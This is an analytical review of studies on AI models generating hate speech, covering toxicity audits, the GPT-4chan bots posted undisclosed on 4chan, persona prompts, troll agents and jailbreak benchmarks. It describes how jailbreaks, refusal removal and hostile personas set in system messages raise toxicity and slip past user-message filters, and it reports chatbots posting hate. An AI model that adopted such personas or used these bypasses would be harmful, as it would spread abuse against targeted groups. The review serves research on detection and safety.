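GPT-3 dates from 2020 and the models in the rabbit hole study from 2023. Newer models have replaced them all, so these rates don't describe current models. Nobody seems to have repeated the full audit on current flagship models.

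*All You Need Is S P A C E* (Dutta, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2025) is the closest thing to a rerun of the audit. They ran it on a jailbroken Llama 3 and got much the same antisemitism, racism, misogyny and homophobia as from the earlier models. Because the jailbreak had disabled the safeguards, the result is little evidence of what ordinary users would see, but it suggests that safety training had left the underlying associations in place.

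*How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) presents EvoTox, which automates this kind of prompting by having one language model keep revising its prompts to draw more toxic replies from another. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, has tested six newer chatbots on antisemitic and extremist content. According to the OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026), they differed in how well they recognised and countered it, but the results can't be compared with those for PaLM 2 because the test was different. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, concludes that adversarial testing has to be continuous, but practice is far from that, since no one has properly rerun the PaLM 2 test in three years.

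*Navigating the Rabbit Hole* (Magu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) used 190,599 of the released texts, all from Mistral 7B, to study which groups the model attacked as the runs went on. A small Llama model classified all but 240 of them as toxic. People with mental disorders came up often, even though none of the opening sentences mentioned mental illness.

The team drew a network that links two groups if one appears in an output and the other in the next. Terms for people with mental disorders made up 195 of the 24,184 groups and averaged about 2.6 times as many links as the rest, counting repeats. Magu and colleagues conclude that once a run reaches these groups, it tends to stay with them. The procedure may partly explain this. Each answer was the starting point for the next, so a group could remain simply because the model kept the old text and added to it. Models also tend to list diagnoses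 together, which creates many links at once.

They also found that the language became more stigmatising between the first output of a run and the first one that attacked people with mental disorders. But every step asked for more toxicity, so later outputs should be worse whoever they attack. A comparison with attacks on other groups equally late in a run would show whether the increase came from the target or from the repeated requests for more toxicity.

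### Can machine-written hate replace human examples?

ToxiGen improved two detectors. Toxic text is also used to train detoxifiers, which rewrite a toxic sentence as a neutral one with the same meaning and learn from pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›* (Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko, 2025) tested whether models could write the toxic half of each pair.

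They used versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Cogito that had been modified internally so that they don't refuse. The models wrote toxic versions of neutral sentences from ParaDetox, a collection of human-written pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. The team trained a detoxifier on each set of machine-made pairs and tested it on human-written sentences. The overall score combines toxicity removal, fluency and preservation of meaning. The detoxifier trained on human data scored 0.481, and those trained on machine-made pairs scored between 0.428 and 0.459.

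The drop of up to 30% given in the abstract comes from a second experiment, in which the models added abuse to negative film reviews. Detoxifiers trained on those reviews were then tested on a different kind of text, and scores fell to between 0.322 and 0.362. With the same source sentences, the loss was only about 5–11%.

Pletenev and colleagues blame a lack of variety. The human sentences contain 390 different insults, while the machine-made sets based on ParaDetox contain between 293 and 367. The larger Qwen3 model used one swear word 15,413 times, more than twice as often as the most common one in the human data. This repetition could well leave a detoxifier unprepared for rarer insults. A lack of variety can't explain everything, though, because one set based on film reviews had 386 different insults, almost as many as the human data, and still led to a score of just 0.338. Preservation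 of meaning fell sharply in that experiment, so a better explanation is that the toxic and neutral sentences in each pair no longer matched.

The results for detection look more encouraging. In *ToxiLab*, Hui, Guo and colleagues (2025) first asked open-weight models for hateful examples but got refusals and repetitive text. They then fine-tuned Mistral on human-labelled examples and used its output to enlarge the training data for a small detector. The detector's F1 score for hate speech was 0.672 with text from the fine-tuned Mistral, compared with 0.608 with text from the original Mistral and 0.628 with text from GPT-4.

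The gain depended on Mistral's training data. The best result came from training on a mixture of hateful, violent and sexual text. Training on hate speech alone gave an F1 of at most 0.590, worse than no extra training. The mixture also raised the score for sexual content from 0.534 to 0.835, but slightly lowered the one for self-harm. In another comparison, reported in an appendix, F1 for hate speech is only between 0.17 and 0.24, so 0.672 can't be expected in every test.

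| Study | What the machine text was for | What it was compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartvigsen and colleagues | Further training of finished detectors | The same detectors without it | Better on all test sets |
| Hui and colleagues | Extra examples for a detector, alongside human ones | Text from GPT-4 and ordinary Mistral | Better for hate if the generator studied mixed data |
| Pletenev and colleagues | Replacing the toxic half of human pairs | Pairs written by people | Worse in every case |

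These findings are compatible. Training a detector requires texts with correct labels, and a dull, repetitive insult is still an example of an insult. Training a detoxifier requires pairs of sentences with the same meaning, which are harder to get right, and the detoxifier must then work on the insults that people really use. The generators also differed: Hui's team had trained theirs on real hateful text, while Pletenev's team used models that had only lost the ability to refuse and been given a few examples.

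The choice of comparison probably matters most. Neither detection study compared its machine-written text with the same amount of additional human text, so they show that machine-written text can help but not that it is as good as human text. Pletenev's team did make that kind of comparison, and the human data gave better results. They also cite an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, in which models wrote only the neutral half of each pair and the detoxifier did about as well as with fully human data. For detoxification at least, it seems best to collect abusive text from people and have models write the polite versions.

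### Should researchers publish it?

Hartvigsen's team released the ToxiGen statements, the examples they had shown GPT-3, the code for ALICE and two improved detectors. They accept that others could use the methods to spread hate, but argue that ignoring this possibility won't make it go away and that detectors need the data. Microsoft likewise judged that the value for fighting abuse far outweighed the risk. The team left out groups such as white or heterosexual people because they wanted the work to benefit the groups that are usually oppressed.

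The RIT team released 1,344,391 model responses, about 460 million tokens. In their preprint, Dutta and colleagues argue that the benefit outweighs the risk because the work will lead to more robust models. But Arka Dutta also warned in RIT's announcement that public models could become a weapon for spreading hatred. In *AI chatbots are creating more hateful online content*, Guarino (2025) quotes their colleague Ashique KhudaBukhsh on how bots can now produce and spread antisemitic text without people to write it.

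That worry is a reason to think that publishing the text does little harm. Anyone who wants hate speech in bulk can get it from an open-weight model, in whatever style and about whatever group they like, so an archive of old outputs adds little. A large labelled collection is harder to get for people who build detectors. It also lets others study the problem without generating more abuse, as Magu's team did.

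The case for releasing something like ALICE is weaker, because its purpose is to find text that a particular detector gets wrong. Developers can train the detector on those mistakes, but others could use them to get abuse past it. The release does more good than harm only if developers keep their detectors up to date. Three years after ToxiGen, *Lost in Moderation* found that commercial detectors still let through too much implicit hate, so at least some developers had not done this.

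Hui and colleagues were more cautious. They restricted access to their retrained models and used private datasets, which makes misuse harder but also means outsiders can't easily check their results. Pletenev's team published their generation code with a warning about misuse. Their method for switching off refusals was already public, so withholding the code probably wouldn't have stopped a determined person.

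The text can also harm the people who study it. Dutta's team used no outside annotators, and one experienced researcher did all the manual reading. Hartvigsen's team used a pool of 156 paid raters. Using fewer readers exposes fewer people to the text but leaves more labels unchecked, and many of ToxiGen's unchecked labels are probably wrong.

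## GPT-4chan and later deliberate use of models for hate

ToxiGen and the rabbit hole study collected hate speech from models but kept it off social media. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, instead trained a model to imitate one of the internet's most hateful forums and let it post there for days without telling anyone it was a bot. He named the model GPT-4chan and revealed what he had done in a video on 3 June 2022.

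### Ten bots on /pol/

4chan is an anonymous message board. Its busiest section is /pol/, short for "politically incorrect", where racism, antisemitism and conspiracy theories are routine. Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, on a published collection of 134.5 million /pol/ posts written over three and a half years up to 2019. He built the board's thread structure into the system so that the model could join a conversation.

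According to The Next Web, Kilcher first ran one bot, which posted under the flag of the Seychelles. For the second day, he ran nine others alongside it. He switched the first one off after 48 hours, when many users had recognised it as a bot. He then improved the bots and ran them for another day. In all, they wrote more than 30,000 posts in about 7,000 threads.

Later accounts tend to repeat that the bots made 15,000 posts in 24 hours, more than 10% of the total. That total is for /pol/, which gets around 150,000 posts a day, not for 4chan as a whole. Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic* attributes the percentage to Kilcher, though it fits the board's usual traffic. Each bot averaged slightly more than one post a minute.

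Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the posts were hateful, though Kilcher logged the exchanges and offered the logs to researchers. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, spoke of 30,000 discriminatory comments, but that can't be right, because many of the bots' replies contained no text. Engadget says only that the posts frequently included or responded to racist content.

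The empty replies also gave the first bot away. People on /pol/ post empty replies too, but usually with a picture, which the bot couldn't attach. The bot also posted in far too many threads. Users caught it by these habits, and its wording doesn't seem to have helped them much. Before they settled on a bot, some of them blamed undercover government officials. According to Annette Vee's *Automated Trolling* (2022), users of the board see infiltration by federal agents as a constant threat. Kilcher said most users never noticed the other nine bots.

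### Release, removal and the argument over harm

Along with the video, Kilcher released code for running the model on a server and the trained model itself, which anyone could try on Hugging Face. He did not release the code for the bots. The model's documentation warned that it would very likely produce hate speech and strongly advised against using it in the real world without strict limits, although Kilcher had just used it in more or less that way.

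Hugging Face first restricted access, using a feature its engineers had rushed out for the purpose, and soon afterwards disabled the model. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate". However, Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, and one of its employees later said the company should probably have asked him to wait. This history comes from Andrey Kurenkov's article in The Gradient (2022), the fullest account of the affair.

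Kilcher described the project as a prank. He argued that people on /pol/ expect bots and foul language, so the worst he had done was make them wonder why someone from the Seychelles was posting so much. He challenged his critics to name a concrete instance of harm, or even a likely one that GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple script couldn't also cause. He added that most sites require a login, which would have prevented him from posting the way he did, and that even 4chan had blocked him.

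Some critics objected to the experiment itself. Oakden-Rayner said that no ethics board would have approved it, since Kilcher had not asked for consent on a forum whose readers include minors and members of the groups under attack. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, thought the bots had reinforced the board's echo chamber and might have pushed somebody over the edge. Percy Liang and Rob Reich, both of Stanford, wrote a public condemnation that had 360 signatories by early July. They accepted that there can be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as to detect it, but condemned the decision to deploy one deceptively.

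Kurenkov objected more to the release of the model. An abuser with a ready-made model doesn't have to find the data or train on it, and more than a thousand people had already downloaded this one. He compared asking for proof of harm a few days later to publishing a malware toolkit and then noting that nobody had been attacked yet. Kilcher could have given the model only to researchers who asked, as he did with the logs.

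Kilcher was right that nobody had documented an injury from the posts, but the readers were anonymous and no one followed them up, so it is hard to see how anybody could have documented one. The objection about consent doesn't depend on harm. His defence also rests on how bad /pol/ already was. That applies to the bots he ran there, but not to making the model available for download, because anyone with a copy could use it on a gentler forum. The clearest victim of abuse was Oakden-Rayner, who received a stream of hateful messages after criticising the project. The messages came from people rather than bots, and Kilcher condemned them.

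### What fine-tuning added

Kilcher also had a point about GPT-J, which had no safety training to bypass. A prompt containing a few hateful posts would probably have produced more of the same, as it did with GPT-3 for ToxiGen. This raises the question of what he gained by fine-tuning the model.

The main advantage of fine-tuning over prompting is that the model can learn from far more posts. A prompt has to fit into the model's input, which for GPT-J is about 2,000 tokens. That is room for 50 posts if they average 40 tokens each, and the model has to process them again each time it writes. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters, so it could learn from all 134.5 million posts, picking up the board's slang and running jokes, whom its users blame for what, and how their arguments usually go. This leaves the whole input free for the thread the bot is answering. Kilcher was pleased that the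 model could discuss events from long after its training posts ended, which it presumably picked up from the threads.

Fine-tuning also changes what the model does by default. A prompted model writes like a /pol/ user only while the prompt is in place, and the prompt can lose its effect in a long conversation. GPT-4chan wrote that way without instructions, as did every downloaded copy. Fine-tuning can also make a safety-trained model less likely to refuse requests, which is roughly how Hui's team got Mistral to produce hateful examples.

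Nobody seems to have measured how much more hateful GPT-4chan was than a well-prompted GPT-J. Kilcher instead stressed that it beat GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. As Kurenkov explains in The Gradient, all of these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part. A small improvement there could simply mean that fine-tuning had made the answers more random.

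### Who has used models for hate since

Whether models can write hate speech, whether people deliberately use them to do it, and whether everyone else sees more hate as a result are separate questions that are easily confused. ToxiGen, the rabbit hole study and GPT-4chan show that models can write it. Kilcher's bots are also an example of deliberate use, but an odd one, since he wanted to make a video and perhaps write a paper. An early plan was to write up the bots as a kind of Turing test.

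Three main studies cover more ordinary misuse. *GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searched OpenAI's store of custom chatbots. *Say it's only fictional* (Molas and Lopes, 2024), written for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, followed far-right users. *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) is by CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism on large platforms and reports it to them.

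| Study | Where and when | How the team found cases | Cases kept | Share that is text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | OpenAI's GPT Store, March–October 2024 | A language model scored 755,297 chatbots, and two researchers checked those with high scores | 123 hateful chatbots | Not given |
| Molas and Lopes | Far-right groups on 4chan, Telegram, X and Reddit, late 2023 to summer 2024 | Searches for "AI" and "Artificial Intelligence", then reading by hand | 337 messages, comments and images | Not given |
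| CyberWell | Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, January 2025 to February 2026 | Keywords, detection software and review by analysts | 307 posts | Not given |

Custom GPTs, the chatbots in OpenAI's store, are versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up with standing instructions, files and tools. The builder can't change the model's parameters, so these chatbots are a fair test of what instructions alone can do, which seems to be limited. Most of the GPTs came with sample questions from their builders. The hateful GPTs answered about 46% of theirs when Shen and colleagues tested them, the lowest rate among the ten kinds of misuse in the study. Another language model judged what counted as an answer, so the figure is approximate.

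Hateful GPTs were also rare and not very popular. The 123 make up about one in 6,100 of the GPTs collected, and they averaged 129 conversations each. That comes to some 16,000 conversations, about the same as the number of posts Kilcher's bots wrote in a day, and only the user sees a conversation with a GPT. After the team reported 1,804 GPTs for misuse of all kinds, OpenAI removed 1,316 within two weeks. Five builders made new GPTs after their old ones were removed.

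The true number could be higher or lower. The team judged GPTs by their names, descriptions and sample questions, so they would have missed any that concealed their purpose. Their cut-off score also missed about 17% of the misused GPTs in a test sample. On the other hand, the hateful group's typical words include "insult" and the name of Andrew Tate, an influencer notorious for misogyny. Some of these GPTs may simply insult whoever is talking to them, which isn't hate speech.

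The OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* (2026) reports that 58.7% of the custom GPTs tested broke the rules, but the violations were academic fraud, romantic companionship and risky cybersecurity advice. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025) tested 782 GPTs in those same three areas and did not test for hate.

The ICCT study is better evidence of intent. Molas and Lopes read conversations in which far-right users asked one another which tools to use, tested them together and discussed bans. Some said openly that they wanted to make extremist ideas seem normal. They also often complained that requests that had once worked no longer did, and that companies had banned many users. Molas and Lopes conclude that the models had become harder to misuse. This is plausible for 2024, but it rests on complaints from people who may have been unskilled or unlucky.

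A few users paid others to make the material, at prices from $2 a post to $25 for five minutes' work. The report's estimate that a maker could earn up to $2,400 a day would require a new customer every five minutes for eight hours, and the sample contains no evidence of such demand.

### Why the studies find so little text

None of the three studies reports how much of the hate it found was text. Custom GPTs mainly produce text, but about 80% of the misused ones, across all kinds of misuse, could also generate images. Much of the text in the ICCT sample is people discussing AI tools, and they were mostly trying to make pictures, songs and video. The exceptions include racist jokes and flattering accounts of Nazi Germany that users got from ChatGPT.

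CyberWell's AI-made examples are all images, video or audio. TikTok, Instagram and YouTube account for 79.2% of the posts it studied and X for only 8.1%, which CyberWell attributes to X being mostly text. But its analysts recognised AI content by platform labels, watermarks, visible flaws and captions that admitted it. A hateful paragraph copied from a chatbot has none of these, so the study would have found few machine-written posts however many there were.

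These counts may include more pictures than text partly because text is much harder to catch, though people who spread hate may also prefer pictures, which do well on those platforms. Users spotted GPT-4chan because it posted around the clock and left some posts blank, and a person who pastes in a few paragraphs a day does neither. A search of OpenAI's store would also miss someone running an open-weight model at home. None of these counts was designed to cover a platform's own chatbot posting hate, as Grok did on X in 2025.

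### Do people see more hate because of it?

The hateful AI-made posts in CyberWell's collection had 30.3 million views, an average of nearly 99,000 each. Views were spread very unevenly, with one Instagram account having 5.5% of the posts and 18.6% of the views. One creator's song celebrating violence against Jews makes up a significant share of the collection. The platforms eventually removed 63.5% of the posts, ranging from 88.2% on TikTok to 20% on X, but removal often came late. They took down 87.3% of the posts that glorified or called for violence, yet posts of that kind had collected a third of all the views.

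These numbers don't show whether the total went up. Analysts searched for AI-made antisemitism and found 307 examples, mostly in English. That count doesn't show what share of antisemitic posts is made with AI, and the easiest posts to find are probably those with the most views.

CyberWell also reports a sharp increase from June 2025, after which 98.4% of its examples appeared. The increase may well be real, because new video generators came out around then. But June is also when CyberWell discovered the song and began flagging copies of it, so some of the increase could come from knowing what to search for. CyberWell found that calls for violence, or justifications of it, were more than twice as common in AI-made posts as in its general collection for 2025. The popularity of that one song could account for a good part of this difference too.

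Molas and Lopes go further, writing that far-right users have "accelerated the spread of harmful content" with AI. Their study includes no measurements from before these tools existed and does not count how many people saw the material. Its evidence that public opinion changed consists of some users' belief that they were changing it.

The three studies support the claim that people deliberately use models for hate, and CyberWell's shows that images and video made this way can reach large audiences. Whether people now see more hate overall is still an open question, and for text there is hardly any evidence either way. Answering that question would require taking random samples of what people see on a platform over time, and measuring how much of it is hateful and how much of that a model made. None of the three studies did this.

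GPT-4chan comes closest to an answer, because the bots' share of the board's posts is known. The bots added those 15,000 posts, but each reader reads only a limited number. Suppose 30% of the posts people write on /pol/ are hateful and the bots match that rate. Someone who reads 100 posts will see about 30 hateful ones with or without the bots.

If the same bots again wrote a tenth of the posts, but on a forum where only 2% of posts are hateful, the hateful share would rise to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%, more than double what readers saw before. Kilcher chose a forum where his bots would make about as little difference as possible, so /pol/ carrying on much as usual is poor evidence of what they would do elsewhere.

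## Personas: ChatGPT told to speak as someone else

Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J to make it write like a /pol/ user. Giving a model a persona takes only a sentence, usually in the system message, which holds the model's standing instructions.

In *Toxicity in CHATGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 90 personas this way and measured how abusive each one was. They ran the test in March 2023 on gpt-3.5-turbo, which newer models have long since replaced.

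### Ninety personas and 123 subjects

Most of the personas (69) were historical figures: dictators, elected politicians, journalists, businesspeople and athletes. Another 12 were common names paired with a country, such as "Yumi from Japan". The last nine were descriptions such as "a good person" or "a nasty person". The system message told the model to copy the persona's style and word choice but included no instruction to be abusive.

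ChatGPT did two tasks as each persona. In the writing task, it had to say something about each of 123 subjects, including countries, religions, races, genders, sexual orientations, professions and a few everyday verbs and adjectives. Some requests were for something good about the subject and others for something toxic, and the main results come from the negative requests. The team collected five answers for each persona and subject. In the continuation task, ChatGPT completed each of 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts once per persona. The two tasks produced just over half a million texts.

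Deshpande and colleagues scored the texts with Perspective. For the writing task, they averaged the highest scores from each set of five answers. They also measured the probability of responding, which is the share of requests for toxic text that the model answered instead of refusing. They identified refusals by stock phrases, such as an apology at the start, and checked 200 responses by hand.

| Persona | Toxicity, writing task | Probability of responding | Toxicity, continuation task |
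|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| A nasty person | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| A terrible person | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Businesspeople (average) | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Politicians in democracies (average) | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Athletes (average) | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
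| Journalists (average) | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.16 |

The paper's best-known finding, that a persona can make ChatGPT up to six times as toxic, is based on a rise in toxicity score from 0.11 to 0.64. The scoring could explain some of that increase, because a model that refuses most requests has fewer chances to produce a high score in five tries. But toxicity rose about as much in the continuation task, from 0.09 to 0.53, and that task allowed only one try.

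The sixfold increase in toxicity occurred only with an openly nasty character. Dictators scored nearly four times the default in the writing task but less than twice the default in the continuation task. Scores also differed widely between individuals, with Nelson Mandela at 0.13 and Richard Nixon at 0.35. Deshpande and colleagues asked a related OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "bad", and its answers correlated with toxicity at 0.7. ChatGPT seems to have exaggerated each person's reputation, and it produced insults that the real people never uttered.

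Most people on a social platform won't ask an agent for something bad about a country or a religion. When the request was neutral, the average toxicity across personas was only 0.17, but more than 8% of the answers scored above 0.5. Seven of the 90 personas were characters like "a hateful person", and those seven could account for most of that 8%, so the risk from an ordinary persona may be much lower.

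### The groups that fared worst

Averaged over all personas, answers about sexual orientations were the most toxic, at 0.33, followed by those about genders, at 0.31. Answers about races averaged 0.22, the lowest of the categories the team compared. Answers about bisexual and asexual people were more toxic than those about heterosexual people.

Surprisingly, answers about Northern Europeans were more toxic than those about Africans, with scores of 0.29 and 0.10. Answers about men and non-binary people were more toxic than those about women. When ChatGPT spoke as a dictator, it was more abusive about former colonial powers than about other countries.

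Deshpande and colleagues suspect that the human feedback used in safety training protected some groups better than others. Uneven refusals could be one cause. If the model refused more often when asked about African people, fewer abusive answers about them would remain. In the toxicity rabbit hole study, which left the choice of target to the model, women were among the most frequent targets. A model may avoid abusing a group when asked about it by name and still attack that group unprompted.

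### Newer models

The closest repeat of the study is *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025). They translated most of the same personas into Chinese and had four models write about 240 social groups, producing more than 1.4 million texts. For each model, they divided the toxicity with a persona by the toxicity without one.

The "hateful" persona made Qwen-Turbo about 9.4 times as toxic as its default when the request was for something toxic, and "a nasty person" made DeepSeek-V3 more than ten times as toxic. Hunyuan refused far more often, and its toxicity stayed between about 1 and 1.3 times its default even with strongly negative personas. Ernie-4.5-Turbo's toxicity rose to more than 40 times its default, but that default was close to zero, so even a small increase produces a large ratio.

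Liu and colleagues also report that refusals declined when they repeated a request up to ten times. Qwen's refusal rate fell from about 30% to below 20%. This is probably because the team counted a prompt as refused only if the model refused every time, which becomes less likely with each extra try. Each request was independent, so earlier ones can't have affected the model's later responses.

*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) tested an explicitly harmful persona 100 times on each of three models in April 2026. GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode the persona every time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied every time. DeepSeek-V3 never produced an answer, because the service blocked the request or returned an error. That block may not protect a platform that runs its own copy of the model.

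They also tried a milder, sarcastic persona in conversations of 100 turns, and a language model rated the replies on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini started about 2.8 points away from their default behaviour on harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness, but ended only about 1.1 points away. Gemini hardly changed. The user's side of each conversation was a fixed script about films, money or health, which did little to encourage sarcasm. Hostile replies from other agents might make such a persona last longer.

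Stronger models have some trouble playing bad characters, but this may not make their output less toxic. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 play 800 fictional characters. The average score for staying true to the character fell from 3.21 for heroes to 2.62 for villains. The models often replaced subtle manipulation with crude aggression, which may well raise a toxicity score.

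None of these tests covers the flagship models of late 2026. The results differ so much between models of similar age that an operator would have to test the model it plans to use.

### Why a character answers what an assistant refuses

ChatGPT answered 13% of the requests for toxic text when it had no persona and 96% when told to speak as "a bad person". Safety training makes a helpful assistant likely to refuse such requests, but developers also train models to follow standing instructions, which here assign a different character. In the stories, scripts and forum posts that a model learns from, nasty characters rarely refuse such requests, so the persona makes a refusal less likely even though the request is the same.

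Deshpande and colleagues didn't examine the model's internals, so this explanation is an inference from its behaviour. It is consistent with evidence that personas can also make a model safer. Telling ChatGPT to speak as "a good person" nearly halved its toxicity in the writing task. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that a safety-monitor persona raised refusals on a set of jailbreak attempts from 53.2% to 70.9%, and attributes the increase to models being trained to prioritise opening instructions.

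A persona set in the system message can also get past a filter that checks only the user's messages. The user may make a harmless request, such as asking for a comment on some country, while the persona makes the reply hostile.

### When every account has a persona

On a platform such as Chirper.ai, where each agent has its own description, a hostile persona can shape every post an agent writes for others to read, not just one conversation as in a private chat.

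*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes a simulated technology forum in which each agent's persona included a level of toxicity. Agents labelled "moderately toxic" wrote more toxic text than those labelled "no toxicity", and those labelled "absolutely no toxicity" wrote less toxic text still. This order held in all 30 runs. The simulation's opening posts were more toxic than those on Voat, the real forum used for comparison, with an average score of 0.116 against 0.031, but its comments were less toxic than Voat's. The agents apparently needed less provocation than people did, which makes sense if much of the hostility came from their personas.

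The part of a persona that shapes an agent's behaviour may be hidden from other users. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built a Twitter-like network of 500 agents. Each agent had a private persona in its instructions, based on a survey of American voters, and a short public biography. With full personas, almost no agent followed anyone from the other party. When the researchers removed party membership and lists of loved and hated people and institutions from both texts, cross-party follows rose towards the 21.5% found among US legislators on Twitter. Removing the same statements only from the public biographies changed little.

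This experiment measured political division, not toxicity, but its explanation could apply to both. A person may dislike a group and seldom mention it, but when a persona includes that dislike, it is in the model's input every time the agent acts. Political division stayed the same when Michailidis and colleagues added a harmless detail to the personas, that the agent loved or hated soccer. An agent whose persona lists ten hobbies and one grudge may therefore still bring up the grudge far too often.

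### Agents modelled on real users

A persona can also consist of examples. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) modelled agents on 1,186 people who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election on X. Each agent replied to tweets that the real user had answered, so its replies could be compared directly with the user's.

The team tested six models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3, a small and a large Mistral, DeepSeek V2 and DeepSeek V3. In one version, the model received only a number for the user's political leaning, from −1 for the left to +1 for the right. In the other, it received the user's name, biography and 30 past tweets.

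About 5% of the users' own replies scored above 0.6 on Perspective. Agents given only the users' political leaning rarely wrote toxic replies, whichever model they ran on. Toxicity rose when agents had the users' past tweets, and agents running on the two Google models, Gemini and Gemma, exceeded the users' 5%.

Nudo and colleagues also ranked each reply by toxicity against the 30 tweets in the agent's input. A reply at least as toxic as 27 of them was at the 90th percentile. An agent that matched its user's usual tone would average around the 50th, but most models scored higher. Replies from the Google models often reached the 100th percentile, meaning they were at least as toxic as every tweet in the sample. Some of this may be normal, since people can be harsher in replies than in their other posts. The users' real replies would have been a better comparison.

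The agents exaggerated other traits too. DeepSeek's replies for Republican users matched their politics about 45% of the time when it was given only their political leaning, and 95% when it was given their tweets. For politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. DeepSeek also used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users did. The models seem to have repeated whatever was most distinctive in a user's posts, which for some users was probably their insults.

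The experiment can't show how much of the increase came from the tweets, because the name and biography were added at the same time. It also doesn't show that written descriptions are safe. A number for political leaning doesn't describe temper, and Deshpande's "nasty person" persona produced toxic text without any examples.

### Trolls and the agents around them

Nudo's agents each wrote a single reply, so they couldn't provoke one another. In *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025) studied whole discussions between agents. They used six open-weight models, one smaller and one larger from each of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each discussion started from comments in a real online argument that had turned hostile. Each agent had a 30% chance of being instructed to act as a troll, and the other agents weren't told who the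 trolls were.

The troll instruction reliably produced toxic comments on average, without an elaborate jailbreak. In discussions with a moderator, a troll's next comment after an intervention scored about 0.15 higher for toxicity than another agent's, after the team adjusted for how toxic each had been before. However, the larger Qwen seemed unable to write toxic text, and only the smaller Llama clearly became more toxic as a discussion went on.

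With ordinary instructions, the other agents' toxicity stayed low however many trolls took part. When the researchers told these agents to respond to toxic comments, they became more toxic even in discussions without trolls, and their toxicity rose further as the number of trolls grew.

Each agent saw only the last three comments, so this tests brief exposure. A long thread full of abuse might have more effect.

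### Instructions, examples and other agents' posts

| What the model's input contained | Who tested it | Effect on toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to play a nasty character or a troll | Deshpande and colleagues; Tsirmpas and colleagues | Large increase, though not in every model |
| A real user's past posts, presented as the agent's own | Nudo and colleagues | Increase, in some models beyond the user's own level |
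| Toxic comments by other agents | Tsirmpas and colleagues | Little change |
| Toxic comments by other agents, plus an instruction to respond to toxicity | Tsirmpas and colleagues | Increase, larger with more trolls |

The three studies suggest that a model's response to toxic text depends partly on who appears to have written it. Past tweets showed the agent how it writes, much as a persona does, whereas a troll's comment showed only how somebody else writes, so a model trained to be polite could stay polite in reply. This may also explain why even instruction-trained models often produced toxic continuations of toxic prompts, since those tests required the model to finish the hostile sentence as if it were the same writer.

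None of the studies tested this directly, and they used different models and amounts of text. A proper test would give one model the same hostile posts twice, once as its own and once as another account's.

If the pattern holds, an agent's memory could be a bigger risk than its feed. Many agents receive their own earlier posts as context, so one hostile post could become an example for the next, even if the persona is mild. Instructions meant to make agents lively could also be risky. Telling agents to stand their ground or never let an insult pass may be close to the instruction that made Tsirmpas's polite agents toxic.

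## HateBench: which models write hate speech, and which detectors catch it

Most of the persona studies used Perspective to score what the models wrote, but few researchers had checked how well such detectors work on model-written text. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) did so in *HATEBENCH*, using 11,016 outputs from six models. They labelled every output by hand, so their data also show which models wrote the most hate speech.

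### Six models and two jailbreaks

The six models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the open-weight models Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT, which have about seven billion parameters each. The team asked each model about 34 groups, defined by race, religion, citizenship status, gender, sexual orientation or disability. For each group, the team made three short requests for something good or neutral and three for something bad. Each model answered every request three times in ordinary use and three times under each of two jailbreaks, for a total of 1,836 outputs per model.

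Two researchers used the UN's definition of hate speech to label each output as hate, not hate or a refusal, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement was almost perfect for GPT-4's text (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.961, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only 0.610 for OPT's, so the results for OPT are less certain.

| | Outputs | Hate | Not hate | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
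| Ordinary use | 3,672 | 340 (9%) | 2,051 (56%) | 1,281 (35%) |
| Jailbroken | 7,344 | 3,301 (45%) | 2,146 (29%) | 1,897 (26%) |

Jailbreaks raised the share of outputs that were hateful about fivefold. The totals, 340 without jailbreaks and 3,301 with them, make the increase look larger because there were twice as many jailbroken outputs. Half of the requests in the "ordinary use" test openly asked for something bad, so the label doesn't fit well. If all 340 hateful texts were answers to those requests, the models complied about 19% of the time.

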